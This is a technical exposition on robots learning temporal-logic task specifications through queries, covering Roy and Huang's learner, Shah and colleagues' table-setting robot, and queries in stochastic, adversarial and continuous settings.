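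Roy and Huang compared the two methods only on free traces, where any sequence of sets is allowed. Automata built with the tool MONA led to the same questions and final formulas as the other method in all 100 runs, and runs took at most 13% longer. The small difference is weak evidence about how the methods compare, because the learner first tries a stored pool of up to 5,000 short traces and most comparisons end there. Searching the pool can find a distinguishing trace but can't rule one out, so the complete search is needed more often inside an environment, where many rivals are equivalent to the hypothesis.

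### What the learner can identify

Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent relative to an environment E when

L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

This relation sorts the searched formulas into groups, and all formulas in a group have the same truth value on every feasible trace. Let N_E be the number of groups. Formulas that are equivalent on all traces are also equivalent relative to E, so N_E is at most the number of groups without an environment. In the small hospital example, F b forms one group and F c and F(b ∧ F c) form another, so N_E = 2. With the extra door, each candidate forms its own group and N_E = 3.

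Roy and Huang prove that the learner needs at most N_E − 1 questions after the initial sample and ends with a formula equivalent to the target relative to E. The target determines every label, so no label can delete a formula in the target's group. Each question uses a feasible trace on which the hypothesis and a rival disagree. Formulas in the same group classify that trace the same way, so its label deletes the whole group of either the hypothesis or the rival, and perhaps other groups. This can happen at most N_E − 1 times before only one group is left. The learner stops when no remaining rival is distinguishable from the hypothesis, so every remaining formula is in the hypothesis's group. Because the target's group is never deleted, the hypothesis must belong to it.

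Without the door, the bound for the hospital is one question, which is what the earlier run needed. With the door, the bound is two questions: {a}{b} to separate F b from F c, and {a}{c} to separate F c from F(b ∧ F c).

For larger classes, the bound is high, and in the worst case no learner can do better. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considered a learner that must identify one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n by asking whether particular strings are the right one. An adversary can answer "no" each time, so that each question eliminates a single string and the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions. The same can happen in a hospital if the candidates are "visit ward 1 and no other ward", "visit ward 2 and no other ward" and so on, because each trace satisfies at most one of them and a rejected trace eliminates at most one. If the candidates are instead "visit ward 1 at some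 point", "visit ward 2 at some point" and so on, a trace that visits half the wards eliminates half the candidates whether it is accepted or rejected. Roy and Huang's learner needed few questions in practice, which suggests that robot requirements are mostly of this easier kind.

The theorem assumes that the target is in the searched class, that the labels are right, and that the search finds a feasible distinguishing trace for every pair that has one. Roy and Huang's learner can ask for hints in ordinary language, such as whether something happened in the wrong order, and use the answers to restrict which formulas it searches. Correct hints about the type of problem lowered the average number of labels in environments from 12.5 to 10.5. Incorrect ones broke the first assumption by restricting the search to a class that did not contain the target. The search could then settle on a formula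 in that class that fitted every label, and the success rate fell from 80 of 80 runs to 43 of 80. Hints that only changed the order of the rivals did not cause this drop.

### Four small worlds

Roy and Huang tested the learner in four environments, all deterministic and each with a fixed starting state:

- Office world is a grid of 12 × 9 cells, divided into rooms, with coffee, mail, an office and plants. It has 108 reachable states and seven target formulas, such as "fetch coffee, then reach the office" and "touch no plant before getting coffee".
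- Taxi has 101 states and three targets about collecting and delivering a passenger.
- DoorKey has two layouts, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6, in which an agent needs a key to open a door. They have 62 and 154 states, with four and two targets.

The sixteen target formulas range in size from two to six, and five random seeds for each target give 80 runs. A program, rather than a person, labelled each trace by evaluating the target formula on it. After each run, a separate search with no limit checked whether the learner's formula was equivalent to the target relative to the environment.

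Roy and Huang compared two stopping rules. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner stops only when it has compared the hypothesis with every remaining candidate. Under the shortlist rule, it compares the hypothesis with the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. They combined each rule with four ways of ranking the rivals: smallest first, most similar behaviour first, least similar behaviour first, and a "split" order that prefers traces that about half the candidates accept.

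| Order of rivals | Correct with a shortlist of three | Correct with exhaustive comparison | Average labels, shortlist | Average labels, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| Most similar first | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Least similar first | 41 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Split | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 10.6 | 12.4 |

"Correct" here means equivalent to the target relative to the environment. The theorem predicts the perfect score in the exhaustive column, because the teacher never errs and the class always contains the target. The score mainly confirms that the implementation works and that its search limits did not reduce accuracy in these worlds.

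Every failed run with a shortlist ended because none of the three shortlisted rivals led to a question, although other candidates that differed from the hypothesis remained. This is likely in an environment because an environment makes many formulas equivalent. An exhaustive run discarded about 300 equivalent rivals on average, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. In Office world, for example, any formula that requires the agent to start in a labelled cell is equivalent to "false", since the agent always starts elsewhere. With the smallest-first order, only 5 of the 35 Office world runs with a shortlist succeeded.

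This can happen in the hospital. Suppose the hypothesis is F c, but the nurse wants the robot to visit the ward and then return to a, which is F(c ∧ F a). Suppose also that the shortlist is F X c, X F c and F(b ∧ F c). All three agree with F c on every feasible trace, because the robot never starts in the ward and always enters it from b. The learner would therefore stop and return F c without having tried F(c ∧ F a). Comparing all the rivals avoids this error. Discarding an equivalent rival takes a little computing time but none of the nurse's time, and the average run took under 0.2 seconds.

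### Equivalent to the target, but not the same formula

Only 30 of the 80 exhaustive runs returned the target formula itself. The other 50 returned a formula that agrees with the target on every feasible trace. One example is the earlier Taxi pair, F g ("eventually deliver") and F(p ∧ F g) ("eventually carry the passenger, then deliver").

DoorKey has similar cases. One of its targets is ¬o U k, which requires the door to stay shut until the agent carries the key. The door is locked and opens only with the key, so it always stays shut until then, and the formula is equivalent to F k on feasible traces. A learner that considers small formulas first will tend to return F k. Someone reading that formula would see no mention of the door, although the door may have been the reason for the requirement. As long as the environment doesn't change, both formulas accept the same feasible behaviours.

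### Why random runs are not enough

A complete search needs a complete model. With only a simulator, the learner can instead generate many random rollouts and check whether the two formulas disagree on any of them. A rollout on which they disagree makes a good question, but the learner learns very little if it finds none. Roy and Huang state that failing to find a distinguishing trace by sampling does not establish equivalence, and their own data show that inferring equivalence this way can be badly wrong.

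Their evidence comes from a final check the learner can run on a finished hypothesis. The check draws P new random traces, has the teacher label them, and passes the hypothesis if it gives the right verdict on all of them. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such traces would pass with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is no more than e^(−εP). Setting this last bound equal to δ guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that either some test fails or the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For 60 tests and 95% confidence, the limit is 5%. The idea goes back at least to Angluin, who suggested random testing as a practical substitute for asking an expert whether a hypothesis is exactly right, and said explicitly that it yields only approximate identification.

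Roy and Huang applied the check to the hypotheses from the shortlist runs. Across all four orders, 135 of these hypotheses were wrong in the environments. Sixty random rollouts exposed 3 of the 135, and 300 exposed 21. But on free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses.

The guarantee was not violated. For the wrong hypotheses that passed, Roy and Huang estimated the error rate from 20,000 rollouts of a randomly acting agent and found at most 0.2%, far below the check's guaranteed limit of 5%. At a rate of 0.2%, 60 rollouts have about an 11% chance of including a disagreement, and 300 have about a 45% chance.

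But a robot does not act at random once it has a specification. A taxi that picks among six actions at random for about ten steps will seldom collect a passenger and take them to the right place, so random rollouts rarely test what a formula requires of a delivery. The check exposed none of the 15 wrong hypotheses in Taxi, even with 300 tests, and only 6 of 105 in Office world, though it exposed all 15 in DoorKey. A planner given one of these wrong formulas will steer towards whatever satisfies it, which may be the kind of trace that random runs almost never contain. The error rate on random behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the robot's error rate in use.

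Random testing also requires more work from the person, because sixty tests need nearly five times as many labels as the learner needed for an exhaustive run, including the initial traces. The complete search found the missing disagreements with two to four additional labels on average.

Sampling could still help as a first attempt before a complete search, as the pool of short traces does. The sampler could, for instance, steer the agent towards traces that satisfy one formula and violate the other, instead of choosing actions uniformly. Even then, failing to find such a trace would not show whether the two formulas are equivalent.

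### How many questions the environment saves

With the smallest-first order, an exhaustive run used 12.5 labels on average in environments and 16.2 on free traces. The two sets of experiments used different targets, so the environment may not account for the whole difference. The free-trace targets go up to size seven, and larger targets need more labels. Among targets of the same size, the gap is smaller, at 15.7 against 14.0 labels for size five and 18.6 against 18.4 for size six (where the environments contribute only a single target). The theorem makes a saving plausible, since an environment can only merge groups of formulas and so can only lower the bound. But measuring the environment's effect would require running the same targets with and without it, which Roy and Huang did not do.

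Roy and Huang also subtract the ten initial traces from 12.5 and report that the learner needed 2.5 further questions on average, which is probably too low. Some runs in environments used only five labels in total, which is possible only if repeated initial traces count once, and short random traces from a fixed starting state will often repeat. With the same order of rivals, the shortlist runs used 8.7 labels on average, so the initial traces accounted for at most 8.7. If both rules started from the same traces, as the shared random seeds suggest, the exhaustive learner needed at least 3.8 further questions on average. That is still a small number, but it reduces the apparent advantage over free traces, where the corresponding figure is 6.2.

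### How far the method reaches

The search must be able to list the environment's states, and the largest environment in the tests has 154. Each yes-or-no fact added to the world, such as whether a door is open or a shelf is full, can double the number of states. Twenty such facts give about a million combinations for each position of the robot.

In practice, the search during learning is not fully complete either. The implementation stops each search after 30 actions and treats a comparison that reaches this limit as undecided. The learner then skips the rival instead of discarding it as equivalent. This is safer than treating the failed search as proof of equivalence, but the learner may still end with the wrong formula if the target is among the skipped rivals. The unlimited search at the end showed that this had not happened in any of the 80 runs. It could happen in a larger building,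 where separating two requirements may require more than 30 actions.

The list of formulas grows even faster than the list of states. For targets of size seven on free traces, the learner searched up to size eight and generated as many as 5.1 million formulas. One run with a limit of nine generated 31.4 million, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Because the learner builds candidates in order of size, it finds short formulas. The repaired hospital requirement F(b ∧ F c) ∧ (¬c U b) has size nine, but the equivalent ¬c U (b ∧ F c) has size six, and the learner identified free targets of this form. Longer missions are too large for this search. For example, "visit a, then b, then c, and never enter d" has size eleven when written as F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) ∧ G ¬d.

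In the main experiments, Roy and Huang also gave the learner information it wouldn't have with a real user by setting the size limit to one more than the size of the target. A user who cannot write the formula cannot say how long it is. If the limit is too low, it excludes the target, which is the problem LtlTalk had, and if it is too high, the learner may run out of memory.

Roy and Huang tested the learner with a simulated teacher rather than people, and the teacher labeled every trace correctly. The method depends heavily on correct labels, because a single wrong one deletes the target formula and everything equivalent to it, and the procedure never restores a deleted formula. They list a study with human users and noisy labels as future work.

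## Setting a dinner table: queries planned as policies and performed by a robot

In Roy and Huang's experiments, each query was a single trace and a program gave the verdict. Some years earlier, Ankit Shah and Julie Shah, working with Wadhwania, had a robot arm perform its queries on a real table while people watched and judged. The task was to lay a place setting, and the order of some steps mattered because the bowl sits on a small plate, which sits on a dinner plate. *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2020) outlines the procedure. A user demonstrates the task a couple of times. The robot then performs it in a way that it cannot predict to be acceptable or unacceptable, and asks the user for a verdict.

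### Acting on a belief over formulas

The robot holds a belief P over a finite set of LTL formulas, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is what the user wants. The belief starts as a prior over formulas built from common temporal patterns, and the robot updates it after each demonstration. Among the formulas that fit a demonstration, the update favours the most restrictive. This works well if users vary the order when they don't care about it. But if a user always puts the plate down before the bowl out of habit, the robot gets growing evidence for an ordering rule that the user didn't intend.

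The candidates may also conflict, so a robot with such a belief needs some way to decide which of them to satisfy. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, define four possible goals:

- Most likely: satisfy the single most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: satisfy formulas with as much total probability as possible.
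- Chance constrained: keep only the most probable formulas, enough to reach a total probability of 1 − δ, and apply minimum regret to those.

Minimum regret gives a trace w the reward

R(w) = Σ P(φ) · r(w, φ),

where r is 1 if w satisfies φ and −1 if it does not. Suppose three formulas have probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and a run can satisfy either the first two or the third. Maximum coverage chooses the first two, although there is only a 20% chance that the user wants either of them. Minimum regret chooses the third, which scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

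Shah and colleagues compared three of these goals on a table with eight objects. Their belief came from 30 demonstrations and contained 25 formulas. The true formula was only the fourth most probable.

| Goal | Formulas used | Errors in 20 runs on the robot | Errors in 20,000 simulated runs | Different placement orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
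| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so a robot following it broke that rule about half the time. The minimum-regret policy almost never made an error, but it used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders because it follows every rule that might be real, including rules the user never had in mind. Asking the user questions can eliminate those extra rules.

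### Compiling the belief into a planning problem

To plan for a whole belief, the robot has to track what every formula still requires. Shah and colleagues do this with formula progression, the technique that Roy and Huang later used for pairs of formulas. Let m be the list of remainders, one per formula, and let x be the state of the world. An action a leads from x to x′ with probability T(x, a, x′), and f(x′) is the set of propositions true in x′. The combined planning problem has states (m, x) and the transition probabilities

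T*((m, x), a, (m′, x′)) = T(x, a, x′) if progressing m through f(x′) gives m′, and 0 otherwise.

Roy and Huang's triples have the same structure, with two formulas and no randomness. The result here is a Markov decision process, which any standard reinforcement learning method can solve. The table with eight objects has 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, and its belief produces 3,025 lists of remainders, so there are 774,400 combined states.

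A smaller example has a fork, a plate and a bowl, and two candidates:

- φ₁ = G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with probability 0.3: never place the fork, place the bowl at some point, and place the plate before the bowl.
- φ₂ = G ¬fork ∧ F bowl, with probability 0.7: the same without the rule about the plate.

φ₁ implies φ₂, because it contains every clause of φ₂ and one more. Tracked separately, φ₁ has four possible remainders and φ₂ has three, which would make twelve combinations. Only five can occur:

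| What the robot has done | Remainder of φ₁ | Remainder of φ₂ | Reward | Probability that the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | φ₁ | φ₂ | 0 | run not over |
| Placed the plate | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | 0 | run not over |
| Placed the plate, then the bowl | G ¬fork | G ¬fork | 1.0 | 1 |
| Placed the bowl first | false | G ¬fork | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Placed the fork | false | false | −1.0 | 0 |

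A run ends in a terminal state, where every formula is satisfied, violated or reduced to a prohibition such as G ¬fork, which counts as satisfied. Placing the bowl first earns a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A robot planning only to do the task well will therefore place the plate first and earn the full reward of 1.0, whichever formula is correct.

### Choosing the query and carrying it out

That safe run makes a useless query, because the user will accept it under either formula. The team instead used uncertainty sampling, a common strategy in active learning, which picks the example whose label is hardest to predict. The probability that the user accepts a run ending in m is

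P(accept) = ½ (1 + R(m)),

so the least predictable run ends in the terminal state where |R(m)| is smallest. In the example, the three terminal states have absolute rewards of 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0, and the query is to place the bowl first. If the user accepts, φ₂ becomes more probable; if the user objects, φ₁ does.

Uncertainty sampling is justified here because the formula fully determines the verdict when users never err. The information a verdict gives about the formula then equals the uncertainty about the verdict. For a 70:30 split, this is 0.88 bits, which is all the uncertainty in the belief. Roy and Huang's "split" order is similar but gives every candidate equal weight.

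To carry out the query, the robot solves the same planning problem with a different reward. The chosen terminal state has a reward of 1, states on a path to it have 0, and all others have −1. Placing the plate first now gives a reward of −1 because it makes the chosen state unreachable, so the robot picks up the bowl. The query needs no separate constraint to exclude impossible behaviour, because a policy can only choose actions that the environment model allows. The robot has to perform behaviour that the user may find unacceptable, but this matters little when the worst outcome is a bowl in the wrong place.

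The rule for choosing a terminal state can pick one that the environment cannot produce, because it minimizes |R(m)| over all the terminal states that the formulas allow and does not check whether they are reachable. In the hospital without the extra door, suppose F c and F c ∧ (¬c U b) are equally probable. The least predictable outcome is then to enter the ward before the disinfection room, which is impossible there. Every move from a leads to b and has a reward of −1, so a robot that may wait would stay in a, and the nurse would see it stand still. At the dinner table, the problem is less likely to arise because the robot can pick up the objects in any order. In other environments, the rule should compare only the terminal states that are reachable in the combined problem.

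The definition of a terminal state also excludes some useful queries. Suppose the two candidates are F bowl and F bowl ∧ F fork. A robot that places the bowl and stops produces a distinguishing trace, since the first formula holds and the second does not. But F fork is still open, so the state is not terminal and the rule never selects it. The user would have to distinguish the two formulas with a demonstration that leaves the fork out.

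The method also assumes that users always assess correctly. With only φ₁ and φ₂ in play, a single verdict would then decide between them. If users instead gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a rejection of the bowl-first run would raise the probability of φ₁ to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79,

and the robot should perhaps ask again. A belief can represent this remaining doubt, whereas Roy and Huang's learner deletes formulas for good. But the robot benefits only if its update allows for errors.

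### Active queries, random queries and more demonstrations

The team first tested the method in a simulated world with up to five waypoints to visit and five threats to avoid. In each run, a program sampled a target formula and generated two demonstrations that satisfied it. The robot then learned in one of three ways. With active learning, it made the queries described above. With random learning, it chose actions at random and asked for a verdict on the result. With demonstration-only learning, it received additional correct demonstrations instead of verdicts. The team did 200 runs for each number of additional examples from one to six.

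The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number of clauses that appear in either. φ₁ and φ₂ share two of three clauses, so their similarity is 2/3. A belief's score is the average similarity of its formulas to the one the user wants, weighted by probability. If the user wants φ₂, the belief in the example scores 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9.

Active learning gave the highest similarity to the target, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Learning only from demonstrations left the robot about as certain as active learning did, but more often certain of the wrong formula. The team suggests that repeated, identical demonstrations strengthen the robot's belief in an over-restrictive formula that happens to fit them. Another correct demonstration can show that a different order is acceptable only if the demonstrator happens to use that order, whereas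 a query can test it directly.

An earlier experiment by Shah and Shah included a fourth method, which built queries by modifying only the most likely formula. This method left more uncertainty in the robot's belief than active learning did, which suggests that using the whole belief to choose queries is worth the extra computation.

The similarity score compares clauses as written and ignores the environment. If the robot could not place the bowl before the plate, φ₁ and φ₂ would accept the same feasible traces, but a robot that learned the wrong formula would still score only 2/3.

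### People teaching a real robot

In the user study, the robot arm moved five objects from one table to another. Task 1 required all five objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order, and the knife and fork could be placed at any time. Task 2 required the dinner plate and then the bowl, allowed the knife and fork, and prohibited the small plate. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three queries, then watched the robot perform the task three times using what it had learned. Participants gave each verdict only after the robot had finished.

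Eighteen people took part in person, all on Task 1, but hardware failures ended three sessions. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and twelve more people, six on each task, commanded the robot remotely and watched it by video. About two fifths of the 27 people whose data were kept had worked with robots or automated systems before.

The robot set the table correctly in every test run. The median similarity between its final belief and the intended formula was 0.83 overall (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94), 0.87 for Task 1 and 0.78 for Task 2. The intended formula was the most probable one for 14 of the 21 participants on Task 1 and 2 of the 6 on Task 2.

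A perfect record in the test runs is consistent with these less impressive figures. A robot that plans by minimum regret also follows rules it only suspects, and following an unnecessary rule about the knife would not cause a mistake. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether the robot had learned which orders were optional, though learning this was a main reason for asking questions. There were also only 81 runs, so even if they were independent, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

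The study had no group that taught the robot by demonstrations alone or judged random queries, so only the simulation supports the claim that active queries work better. The experimenters also told participants which arrangement to teach. People with their own, vaguer preferences may find it harder to say whether a bowl placed first is acceptable.

In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) extended the method so that the robot also chooses whether to ask for a demonstration or a verdict. He reports that this choice lets the robot converge on the true specification even when the teacher doesn't select demonstrations for their teaching value.

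### When chance decides part of the trace

A fixed plan is enough for a query if every action has the intended effect. Suppose a query requires three grasps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The robot produces the planned trace with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the user sees a different trace in more than a quarter of attempts. If the robot may retry each failed grasp once, the probability rises to 0.99³ ≈ 0.970. A fixed sequence of three grasps can't include these retries, because the robot doesn't know in advance which grasp will fail.

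It needs a policy, a rule that chooses each action according to what has happened so far. As *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*

 (2025) sets out, fixing a policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, so each policy gives every trace a probability. The planned trace itself has no special importance, since any trace in the specification difference will do. For two candidates φ and ψ, a good query policy σ is therefore one that maximises

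Pr^σ( w ∈ L(φ) △ L(ψ) ).

Solving the combined planning problem computes this. Let s consist of the world state and both remainders, and let V(s) be the highest probability of ending in a disagreement from s. V(s) is 1 if stopping in s would give the formulas different verdicts. Otherwise, it is the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V(s) = 0 where no disagreement is reachable. In a deterministic world, V is always 0 or 1, and the calculation reduces to Roy and Huang's search.

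In the hospital with the extra door, suppose the robot tries to drive from a to the ward but is diverted into the disinfection room, b, 20% of the time. For F c and F(b ∧ F c), V is 0.8 at the start. Once the robot has entered b, the two formulas agree on everything it can still do, so it should stop and start again without asking the nurse anything. If it carried on to the ward and asked, it would waste a question.

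Shah and colleagues' table-setting model already includes chance, since each placement succeeds with probability 0.8 in simulation, and the solution is a policy that can retry. The query reward could be finer, however, because it gives −1 to every terminal state except the chosen one, even to a state with a 0.6 probability of acceptance. If a slip puts the chosen state out of reach, the reward doesn't favor the next most informative state over any other.

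### When someone else decides part of the trace

Other people can also affect the trace. Return to φ₁ and φ₂, and suppose the robot wants to place the bowl first, with a success rate of 0.8 per attempt. Alone at the table, it can retry until it succeeds, so it brings about the disagreement with probability 1. Now let a second person stand at the table who may put down the plate after a failed attempt, which ends the chance of a disagreement. If that person does so half the time, the probability v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × v, so v ≈ 0.89. If the person always does so, only the first attempt counts and v = 0.8. A robot that knows nothing about the person's habits can rely only on the last figure. In general, it would look for the policy σ that achieves

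max over σ, min over τ, of Pr^(σ,τ)( w ∈ L(φ) △ L(ψ) ),

where τ is the behaviour of everyone else.

Chinchali, Livingston and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Model Identification and Task Satisfaction*, solve a related problem, in which a robotic car wants to find out whether the car behind is following it. They use an adversarial Markov decision process, where each transition depends on an action by the robot and an action by an opponent. Each candidate model i consists of such a process Mᵢ and a formula φᵢ about how the opponent responds, such as "if the robot enters lane 1, the other car is in lane 1 within two steps". Two models are distinguishable in probability from a state s if, for at least one of the two processes,

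min over C, max over E, of Pr( s ⊨ φᵢ ∧ φⱼ ) < 1,

where C is the robot's policy and E the opponent's. This means that the robot has a policy under which no opponent can be certain of satisfying both formulas.

The algorithm takes the most probable model, looks for another that is distinguishable from it, and applies the policy that minimises the opponent's best chance of satisfying both formulas. It then eliminates every model whose formula the observed run violates and updates the probabilities of the rest. The algorithm finds the true model with probability 1 if that model is on the list, its opponent can always satisfy the model's formula, and all pairs of models are distinguishable from every state. The proof relies on repetition, since an opponent who can hide the difference with probability 0.9 in each round has only about a 0.5% chance of hiding it for 50 rounds.

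Chinchali and colleagues illustrate this with simulated trials on a five-lane road. The robot quickly recognised a car that always followed it, and took longer to recognise one that only stayed within a lane of it. These trials need no human labels, because the candidates are models of the environment and the other car's behaviour provides the evidence. When the candidates are specifications, the robot can't learn whether the user likes a run by observing it repeatedly.

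A specification learner would also have to change their objective, which rewards any run that violates φᵢ ∧ φⱼ, including runs that violate both formulas. Such runs don't occur when one of the two formulas describes the true environment. But a robot at the dinner table can violate both φ₁ and φ₂ at any time by placing the fork, and the user's objection would not help it choose between them.

### Which assumptions about other actors make sense

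One can try to describe other people's behaviour with a formula E and search for queries among the traces that satisfy it. This can fail in a way that a map of rooms doesn't, because an environment, like an agent, has to act without knowing the future, as Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues point out in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*. They therefore call a set of traces a proper environment specification only if it is non-empty and each of its traces can arise from an environment strategy that guarantees E whatever the agent does.

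Suppose the hospital staff promise that if the robot ever goes to the ward, the corridor will be clear at all times:

(F ward) → (G clear).

A trace in which the corridor is blocked and the robot never goes to the ward satisfies this formula. But staff who let the corridor become blocked can't be sure of keeping their promise, because the robot may still decide to go, and they can't undo the earlier blockage. They can guarantee the promise only by keeping the corridor clear from the start. Aminof and colleagues call the traces that remain possible under such guarantees the core of E, and here the core is G clear.

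If two candidate specifications differ only in what the robot may do while the corridor is blocked, a solver will find a distinguishing trace that satisfies E. But staff who reliably keep the promise would never produce that trace, so the nurse would again be judging a case that cannot arise. The learner should search the core instead.

Aminof and colleagues show that the traces of a planning domain always form a proper specification, even when actions have several possible outcomes. The hospital's movement rules are therefore proper. Adding constraints on what others will do can make the specification improper, and checking each constraint separately is not enough, because the conjunction of two proper specifications can be improper. Their algorithm for checking an LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, so it suits short promises like the one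 about the corridor better than a long list of rules.

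## Speed and acceleration limits: distinguishing trajectories in continuous space

On a map of rooms, a move from a to b takes one step whether the robot drives two metres or twenty. Such a map can show whether the robot disinfected before it entered the ward, but not whether it arrived in time. Suppose a nurse wants a sample taken to a counter 6 m away, and the remaining candidate specifications are "within 4 seconds" and "within 8 seconds". The queries the robot can perform now depend on its top speed and acceleration. The environment model therefore needs equations of motion, and the formulas need to refer to metres and seconds.

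### Deadlines and margins

Signal temporal logic (STL), the counterpart of LTL for continuous quantities, describes a trajectory, here the robot's position and speed at every moment. Instead of propositions, STL has predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a numerical function of the robot's state. Its temporal operators carry time intervals, so F[0,8] p means p holds at some moment in the first 8 seconds, and G[0,8] p means p holds throughout those 8 seconds. If x is the distance the robot has covered, the nurse's two candidates are F[0,4](x − 6 ≥ 0) and F[0,8](x − 6 ≥ 0).

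STL formulas also have a numerical value on each trajectory, called robustness and written ρ. It measures how far the trajectory is from changing its verdict. Tumova and colleagues give the rules:

- For a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, ρ is the value of μ at that moment.
- For ¬φ, it is −ρ(φ).
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- For F over an interval, it is the largest value of ρ(φ) in the interval, and for G the smallest.

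A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Suppose the robot is 3 m along after 4 seconds and 7 m after 8 seconds, and never reverses. The robustness is then 3 − 6 = −3 for the 4-second formula and 7 − 6 = 1 for the 8-second formula. The nurse would see the robot halfway to the counter at 4 seconds and a metre past it at 8 seconds.

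### The query as an optimisation problem

A distinguishing trajectory has to obey the laws of motion, satisfy one formula and violate the other. With robustness, one can also require it to do both clearly. Let the robot choose an acceleration uₖ every Δ seconds and hold it until the next choice. With xₖ and vₖ for its position and speed at those moments, the query is any choice of accelerations such that

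xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δ·vₖ + ½Δ²·uₖ,

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + Δ·uₖ,

|vₖ| ≤ 1, |uₖ| ≤ 0.5, x₀ = v₀ = 0,

ρ(φ) ≥ m and ρ(ψ) ≤ −m.

The first three lines replace L(E) for a robot that starts at rest, with a top speed of 1 m/s and a top acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The last line replaces the specification difference, with a margin m. If the constraints have no solution, the solver must swap φ and ψ and try again. For two deadlines, the swap is pointless because a robot that meets the early deadline also meets the late one.

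At full acceleration, the robot needs 2 seconds to reach 1 m/s and covers 1 m in that time. The remaining 5 m take another 5 seconds, so it passes the counter after 7 seconds at the earliest. Any trajectory that arrives between 7 and 8 seconds distinguishes the two specifications, because it satisfies "within 8 s" but violates "within 4 s".

For any two deadlines S and T, with 2 ≤ S < T, the largest possible margin m is the smaller of (T − S)/2 and T − 7. The robot must be no further than 6 − m metres along at time S and must reach at least 6 + m metres by time T. It covers at most T − S metres in between, so m cannot exceed (T − S)/2. Starting from rest, it can travel at most T − 1 metres by time T, so m cannot exceed T − 7 either. The robot can achieve the smaller of these limits, leaving a little late if necessary. In a model with only the speed limit, the robot moves at 1 m/s from the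 start, so the limit T − 7 becomes T − 6.

| Deadlines | Largest margin, speed limit only | Largest margin, speed and acceleration limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s and 8 s | 2 m | 1 m |
| 7.5 s and 8 s | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 6.5 s and 7.2 s | 0.35 m | 0.2 m |
| 6.2 s and 6.5 s | 0.15 m | none, the robot misses both |

The last row is the continuous version of the robot that drives through a wall. With only the speed limit in the model, the earliest arrival is 6 seconds, so the learner may plan a query trajectory that arrives in 6.35 seconds, but the real robot takes at least 7. If the nurse wants delivery within 6.5 seconds, she will see the robot arrive too late and reject the trajectory. A learner that applies her answer to the planned trajectory will delete "within 6.5 s" and keep "within 6.2 s". Adding the acceleration limit prevents this because every feasible trajectory violates both formulas,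 so no query can distinguish them.

The candidates are again equivalent, but this time because the robot can satisfy neither. In the hospital without the extra door, it could satisfy both. Picking one without telling the nurse that the robot cannot meet her deadline would be a mistake. Tumova and colleagues list remedies for an unachievable specification, including revising it, finding the behaviour that violates it least, and giving the robot new skills.

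The result also depends on whether "arrive" means stopping at the counter. If it does, the robot needs 2 seconds and 1 m to brake. It spends 2 seconds accelerating, 4 at full speed and 2 braking, for a total of exactly 8 seconds, so it can meet "within 8 s" with no margin.

### Turning the problem into constraints for a solver

The equations of motion above are linear, and so is the requirement to violate the early deadline. If Δ is 0.5 s, violating "within 4 s" means xₖ ≤ 6 − m at each of the nine sample times from 0 to 4 seconds. Satisfying "within 8 s" is harder to write down, because the robot has to be past the counter at some sample time and the solver may choose which. The usual device is a variable δₖ for each sample time, which can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

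xₖ ≥ 6 + m − M(1 − δₖ) for k = 0, …, 16,

δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ₁₆ ≥ 1.

When δₖ is 1, the robot must be at least m past the counter. When δₖ is 0, subtracting M removes the restriction, provided M is large enough; for a robot that never reverses, M = 6 + m suffices. The last line requires at least one δₖ to be 1. Tumova and colleagues give a similar encoding in which ρ is a variable, and they credit the approach to Raman and colleagues (2014). To encode nested formulas, one applies the same method to each part.

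The result is a mixed-integer program, with continuous variables for the motion and whole-number variables for the logic. Solvers typically use branch and bound. They first solve an easier problem in which each δₖ can take any value between 0 and 1. They then fix the δₖ to 0 or 1 one after another, abandoning any branch that has no solution or cannot improve on the best one found. If they abandon every branch without finding a solution, they have proved that none exists. A learner needs this proof before it discards a rival without asking, and random rollouts cannot provide it. One can also treat m as a variable and maximise it to get the clearest question the robot can perform.

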